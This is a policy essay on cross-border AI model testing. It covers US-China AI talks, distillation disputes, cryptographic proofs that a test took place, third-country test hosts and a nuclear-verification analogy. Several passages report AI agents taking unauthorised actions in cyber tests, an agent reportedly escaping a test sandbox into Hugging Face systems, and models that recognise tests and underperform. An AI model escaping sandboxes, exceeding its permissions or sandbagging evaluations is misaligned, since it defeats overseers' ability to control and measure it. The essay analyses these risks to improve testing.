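The timescales also differ. A security certificate normally lasts five years, whereas the PACEbench conclusion about hacking looked outdated after about one.

The OECD regularly updates its guidelines for chemical tests too, according to *Testing of chemicals*. But publishing a guideline does not change how bacteria respond to a chemical, whereas an AI benchmark loses its value once developers train on it. A guideline for AI would therefore have to describe how to write and check new questions without including the questions themselves. Each laboratory would then use different questions and need linking models to compare their difficulty.

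GLP's separation of laboratory practice from test methods suits AI well for this reason. Rules about keeping transcripts, recording model versions and writing the plan before the test could last for many years, as the OECD's principles have. Inspectors could approve an institute's working practices and revisit them at intervals, while the institute replaced its test questions every few months. Ten years between visits would be too long, though, given how quickly the American testing office has changed.

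## The US-China dialogue and proposals for testing between rivals

China and the United States are still far from allowing visits by foreign inspectors. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but as of early December 2026 neither appears to have published an agreement on testing. The closest thing to one is a sentence in a November speech by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release.

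### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they achieved little. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* criticizes both delegations because neither came from an institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

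Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said there that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety and could hold these talks because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States did not issue a matching statement at the time.

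Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026) reported in mid-September that Bessent was open to discussing shared risks. The first session followed within days, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, where the two sides agreed to continue the AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the next round would be in November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese state news agency continued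 to call it artificial intelligence.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went further than any of this, saying he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is one party's forecast and doesn't commit either government to share a method, a result or a model. Even the incident channel was still vague a week later, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

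Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention testing. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation and rejected global rules, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but the Chinese account doesn't support that, and "minimum guardrails"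 may refer only to the military understanding.

Neither government seems to have published an account of a separate November session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news site Caixin, was still proposing that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

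### Experts without authority

Bessent manages the American side because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. His department has little experience with AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to have trouble coordinating the many agencies that want to take part. CAISI has the government's largest group of testers, but it has no authority over whether a company releases a model. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations, although it published assessments of Chinese models in July and September.

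An executive order in June directed US security agencies to run a classified test of cyber capabilities with CAISI's help. Developers can volunteer a model up to 30 days before release. The government keeps the benchmark secret because its thresholds could reveal what American agencies know about attack and defence. That may be a good reason, but it means the United States can't show its most important cyber test to China, or probably to most of its allies.

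Authority and expertise are just as divided between institutions in China. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, but it specialises in content and data. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but lacks the technical staff to assess a model and the rank to direct other ministries. Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT know how to test models but have no power to set national security policy. CnAISDA looks like CAISI's natural counterpart, but it does no testing itself, so CAISI's engineers would have nobody to compare results with unless China sent staff from one of CnAISDA's members. The choice of member could also cause trouble, because one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US government's list of organisations subject to special export restrictions.

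*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly. This seems a better remedy than waiting for either government to reorganise. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab can compare how they ran Cybench without having the power to block a model, but they need permission, which Bessent and his Chinese counterpart could obtain for them. Authority becomes essential later, if a government wants to act on the other side's result.

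### Access, secrets and distillation

Anyone who has the parameters of a closed model can run it, remove its safeguards and retrain it. OpenAI therefore can't lend a model to Shanghai AI Lab for testing and be sure that the lab hasn't kept a copy. Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system. Asia Society notes that this can sound to Washington like a request for sensitive technology, while American companies work so closely with their government that they look to Chinese officials like part of the national security state. Asia Society also reports that the US Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern about jailbreaks. Under such a rule, a foreign tester couldn't use the model even through an ordinary account.

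This leaves the two sides unequal, since CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models but no Chinese institute can get GPT-5.5 with its safeguards off.

Secrecy concerns apply to the tests as well as the models. Singer would exclude specialist knowledge in areas such as biology from any exchange, along with the prompts that testers use to make models disclose sensitive data. But institutes that hide their prompts can't find out whether prompting explains a gap between their scores. They could reduce this problem by sharing the full prompts for harmless tasks on old models, and only general descriptions of the prompts for dangerous tasks.

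Test results can also reveal secrets. If CAISI told a Chinese institute that a model had failed in every attack it tried on one kind of network, it would also reveal what American testers had managed to get the model to do. A report that an attack had succeeded might help the reader find the flaw the model had exploited.

The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, makes all this worse. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).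 After the release of Kimi K3, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism", as Xiao recounts.

The two sides disagree more about what is fair than about the facts. Distillation is common and generally legal, so the Chinese officials are right that using it is not in itself proof of wrongdoing. But a company can reasonably object when a customer agrees to its terms and then breaks them at scale. The dispute also does not settle how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Two people familiar with those developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

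Testing a model looks much like distilling it, which creates a practical difficulty for evaluators. Both involve sending many prompts and keeping the answers. A few hundred refusals would be of little use to a competitor, but a long agent test can record a strong model working through a difficult attack step by step, which is valuable training material. An American company might therefore let a Chinese institute run a short refusal test but object to an agent test. One compromise would be to let the institute's evaluators read the agent transcripts at the company's premises and take away only their scores and notes.

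### Two views of the same tests

Some Chinese writers accept the case for testing but object to who controls it. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that American institutions write the standards for American products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" can keep competitors out. Dong, a fellow at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, cites Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company first gave to selected institutions. In Dong's view, such access depends more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records.

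This is partly true, since UK AISI receives models with weaker safeguards that Shanghai AI Lab cannot get, however competent its staff are. But a careful company would also limit early access to a powerful hacking tool, and Dong doesn't show which motive was decisive. Dong also writes as if someone certified such models as safe for release, but the American system has no such certificate, which is a different weakness.

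Many Americans worry that China would use safety talks to win concessions on technology. Singer rejects any exchange of advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's safeguards lend his concern some support. They also support exchanging testing methods, because a government that fears a rival's models should want the rival's developers to test them better.

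Xiao criticises the United States for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and China for asking for technical talks without publishing an agenda, which lets the Americans set it. She advised against new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The Commerce Department still tightened Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which left the chip dispute unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China has its own security complaints. Its national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

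The two countries' written policies have more in common than these exchanges suggest. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, the documents were collected in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked one of the most important American ones, Biden's executive order on AI. Documents that share a concern about reliability can also lead to entirely different tests. The study is therefore better evidence of what the two countries could discuss than of what they could measure together.

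Choosing a first subject is awkward because cyber tests are the easiest to compare but also the most politically sensitive, as each government suspects the other of hacking it. Asia Society thinks that biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss, because neither government wants such weapons to spread. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency offers an encouraging example. It has tested Anthropic's models in a top secret setting since April 2024 and helped the company build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Other American developers can now learn how the filter works, and the government did not have to publish its secret questions to make this possible.

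### Exchanging methods or testing open models

Singer proposes that the two sides exchange only test methods. Each side would explain, for example, how it organises a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar case at a Brookings Institution event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He named two subjects, the risk of losing control of a model and the problem of testing models that recognise when they are being tested. He also asked how testers can build sandboxes (isolated computer systems for running agents) that agents can't escape.

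Sandboxes would be a good place to start, because both countries would benefit from better ones even if they never compared test scores. According to Dong, UK AISI reported in August that agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its controlled cyber tests, causing no known harm. Xiao describes a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People then contained it with the help of an open model from Z.ai. If a Chinese agent escaped in the same way and broke into an American hospital's network, American officials might take it for a deliberate attack.

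The main weakness of this approach is that neither side would know whether the other used the methods it had described. Better elicitation can also help a developer build a better product, so each side would probably hold back its best techniques. And discussing methods doesn't show whether two laboratories get the same answer. To find that out, both have to test the same thing.

The institutes could test open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss without any transfer of secrets, and the same models could link the two countries' rating scales. Chinese officials might still find the arrangement lopsided, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest American ones are closed. Chinese companies would get most of the bad publicity because their models are easier to examine, and some might stop publishing them. The institutes could avoid much of this by testing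 the same number of old models from each country and publishing only how far the institutes' results differed from each other.

### Proving that a test took place

Dong proposes a way to include closed models. Modern cryptography, he writes, can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's parameters or data. In an AI test it might work like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's parameters, combined with a secret random number. This fixes the model without revealing it.
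2. The foreign institute sends its questions and the settings for the run.
3. The developer runs the model and returns the answers, with a mathematical proof that the fixed parameters produced them under those settings.
4. The institute checks the proof on its own computers and grades the answers.

The developer could not secretly substitute a safer model or improve an embarrassing answer. These proofs, called zero-knowledge proofs, are sound in principle but take far more computing than running the model, so they would probably be impractical for every step of a long agent test. The developer could instead use hashes to fix all the transcripts in advance, then prove only those the institute picked at random. If 1% of the transcripts were false, 300 random checks would find at least one about 95% of the time.

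A cheaper method uses processors that sign a record of the program they have run. The institute then has to trust the maker of the processor, and neither the Chinese nor the American government would readily accept a chip made in the other country.

Both methods can prove that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that the test was well designed. A cryptographic proof would have confirmed the meaningless score from Japan's faulty first run of GLM-5.3. A proof also would not show that the company serves the same model to its customers, unless the company attached proofs to its ordinary answers too. Dong acknowledges that models may behave differently when they recognise a test and that people will still argue about red lines and the origin of test questions. He therefore wants continuous checks instead of a single certificate.

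Another problem, which Dong doesn't discuss, is that the developer sees the institute's questions, even though the proof hides the model from the institute. The developer has to feed the questions to the model, so after one test DeepSeek would have all of PortBench. The method is therefore most useful for tests whose questions are public or that the institute is ready to retire.

### Singapore, Britain and the Manchester Compact

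A third country could run each side's test without showing the questions to the other side. Xiao recommends third countries only as places for researchers to meet and compare methods without fearing for their visas or reputations. But Singapore's AI Safety Institute, for example, could run an open-weight model on its own machines, using one confidential set of questions from CAISI and another from Shanghai AI Lab. It could give each institute the transcripts from its own questions and publish only the total scores for both sets. Each side would then learn how the model did on the other's test.

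For a closed model, the host would also need the parameters, and an American company would be reluctant to send them abroad for a test that China had helped design. If the company ran the model on its own servers, it would see the questions. The host can solve this only if both sides trust it with their secrets.

Singapore is probably the best host. It helped lead all three of the Network's joint tests, and it hosted the 2025 conference at which Chinese and Western researchers agreed on research priorities. Its membership of the Network could be a drawback for Beijing, since China is not a member. As a small country that depends on good relations with both powers, Singapore has a reason to be fair but is also easy to pressure. American and Chinese observers could watch the runs together, so that neither side had to rely on Singapore's word alone.

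Britain has a separate AI dialogue with China, first held in Beijing on 20 May 2025, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Sun Xiaobao, who heads the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, led a delegation that included officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry. The British group included officials from UK AISI's parent department. The Chinese account mentioned "practical cooperation" but not testing, and the British had published no account when the newsletter appeared. A few days before the dialogue, China's ambassador in London had spoken of the need for risk testing, while warning that some people in Britain stretched the idea of national security too far.

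UK AISI would be a useful partner for Chinese testers because it has examined both American and Chinese models and publishes much of its work. It could compare methods with Shanghai AI Lab on open models such as GLM-5.2 without involving the US government. Cooperation on closed models is much less promising, because American companies could withdraw UK AISI's access to theirs if they thought their secrets were reaching China.

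On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). China, the United States and the EU all belong to the G20, so the compact could include all three, whereas the Network cannot at present.

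Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, because Xi already calls for it and Trump has accepted it for military decisions, but it would do the least for testing. The clause on independent checks matters more, and for that Burnham must persuade Trump, who had rejected global AI rules eleven days earlier. Trump might accept voluntary principles, but each government could satisfy a vague promise of "independent checks" with its existing tests. Governments would probably also insist on a national security exception, as they did for security certificates. Under a modest but useful clause, every signatory would be asked to publish the model version, number of attempts and error margin with each result.

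Britain's position is a little weak because, until it has an AI law, it will be asking others for independent checks while its own institute cannot require a company to hand over a model. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before such a law, according to Business Quarter in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

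Dong notes that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Even if Lewis is right, one Cold War episode is relevant because it involved producing the data needed for arms control.

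In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from distant earthquake detectors. In the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, while many seismologists thought the officials were misreading the signals.

The dispute was over how to convert a seismic magnitude *m* into a yield *Y* in kilotons. The rock under Nevada absorbs more of the shock than the harder, colder rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Seismologists have fitted formulas such as these:

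Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The second formula gives a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula would convert that magnitude to more than 460 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American officials applied a correction for the difference in rock, but their critics considered it too small.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists could work out the yield from its speed without assuming anything about how seismic waves travel to distant detectors. Both sides also recorded the seismic signals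 to compare with the direct measurement. The results helped to settle the argument about how to convert seismic signals into yield. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules that included such measurements, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December.

An AI institute that tests a foreign closed model through its public service can measure the model's ability only after filters have reduced it, much as a distant earthquake station records a weakened signal. Suppose a Chinese team visited an American company and found that a model solved 60% of hacking tasks with its filters off, but 30% through the public service. The odds of success are 3.5 times as high without the filters. If a later model from the company scored 50% through the public service, the team could apply the same ratio and estimate that it would solve about 78% without filters.

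That estimate holds only while the company keeps the same filters, and it would be wrong to use it for another company's model. The American officials' critics had warned against the same mistake, applying what was true of one site to another. A company can change its filters overnight, whereas two explosions could shed light on past and future tests because rock stays the same for thousands of years.

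Testing AI is also harder for other reasons. The two governments owned the bombs tested in 1988, whereas private companies own most frontier models and would have to consent. The governments could check the bombs against a limit in kilotons, but AI has no agreed unit or limit. An AI model might also detect that it is being tested and underperform, which a bomb can't do. In 1988, the visitors' measuring cable might have picked up electrical signals that revealed something about the weapon's design, so engineers developed devices to block them. Protecting secrets is more difficult in an AI test, because a rival could train on the same transcripts that show what a model can do.

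A first exchange of this kind could test two closed models, one American and one Chinese, that their developers had already replaced. The visitors would bring their own questions and watch the hosts run them, and the hosts would run their own test on the same model. Both teams would then compare scores before the visitors left, so that they could check the settings together.
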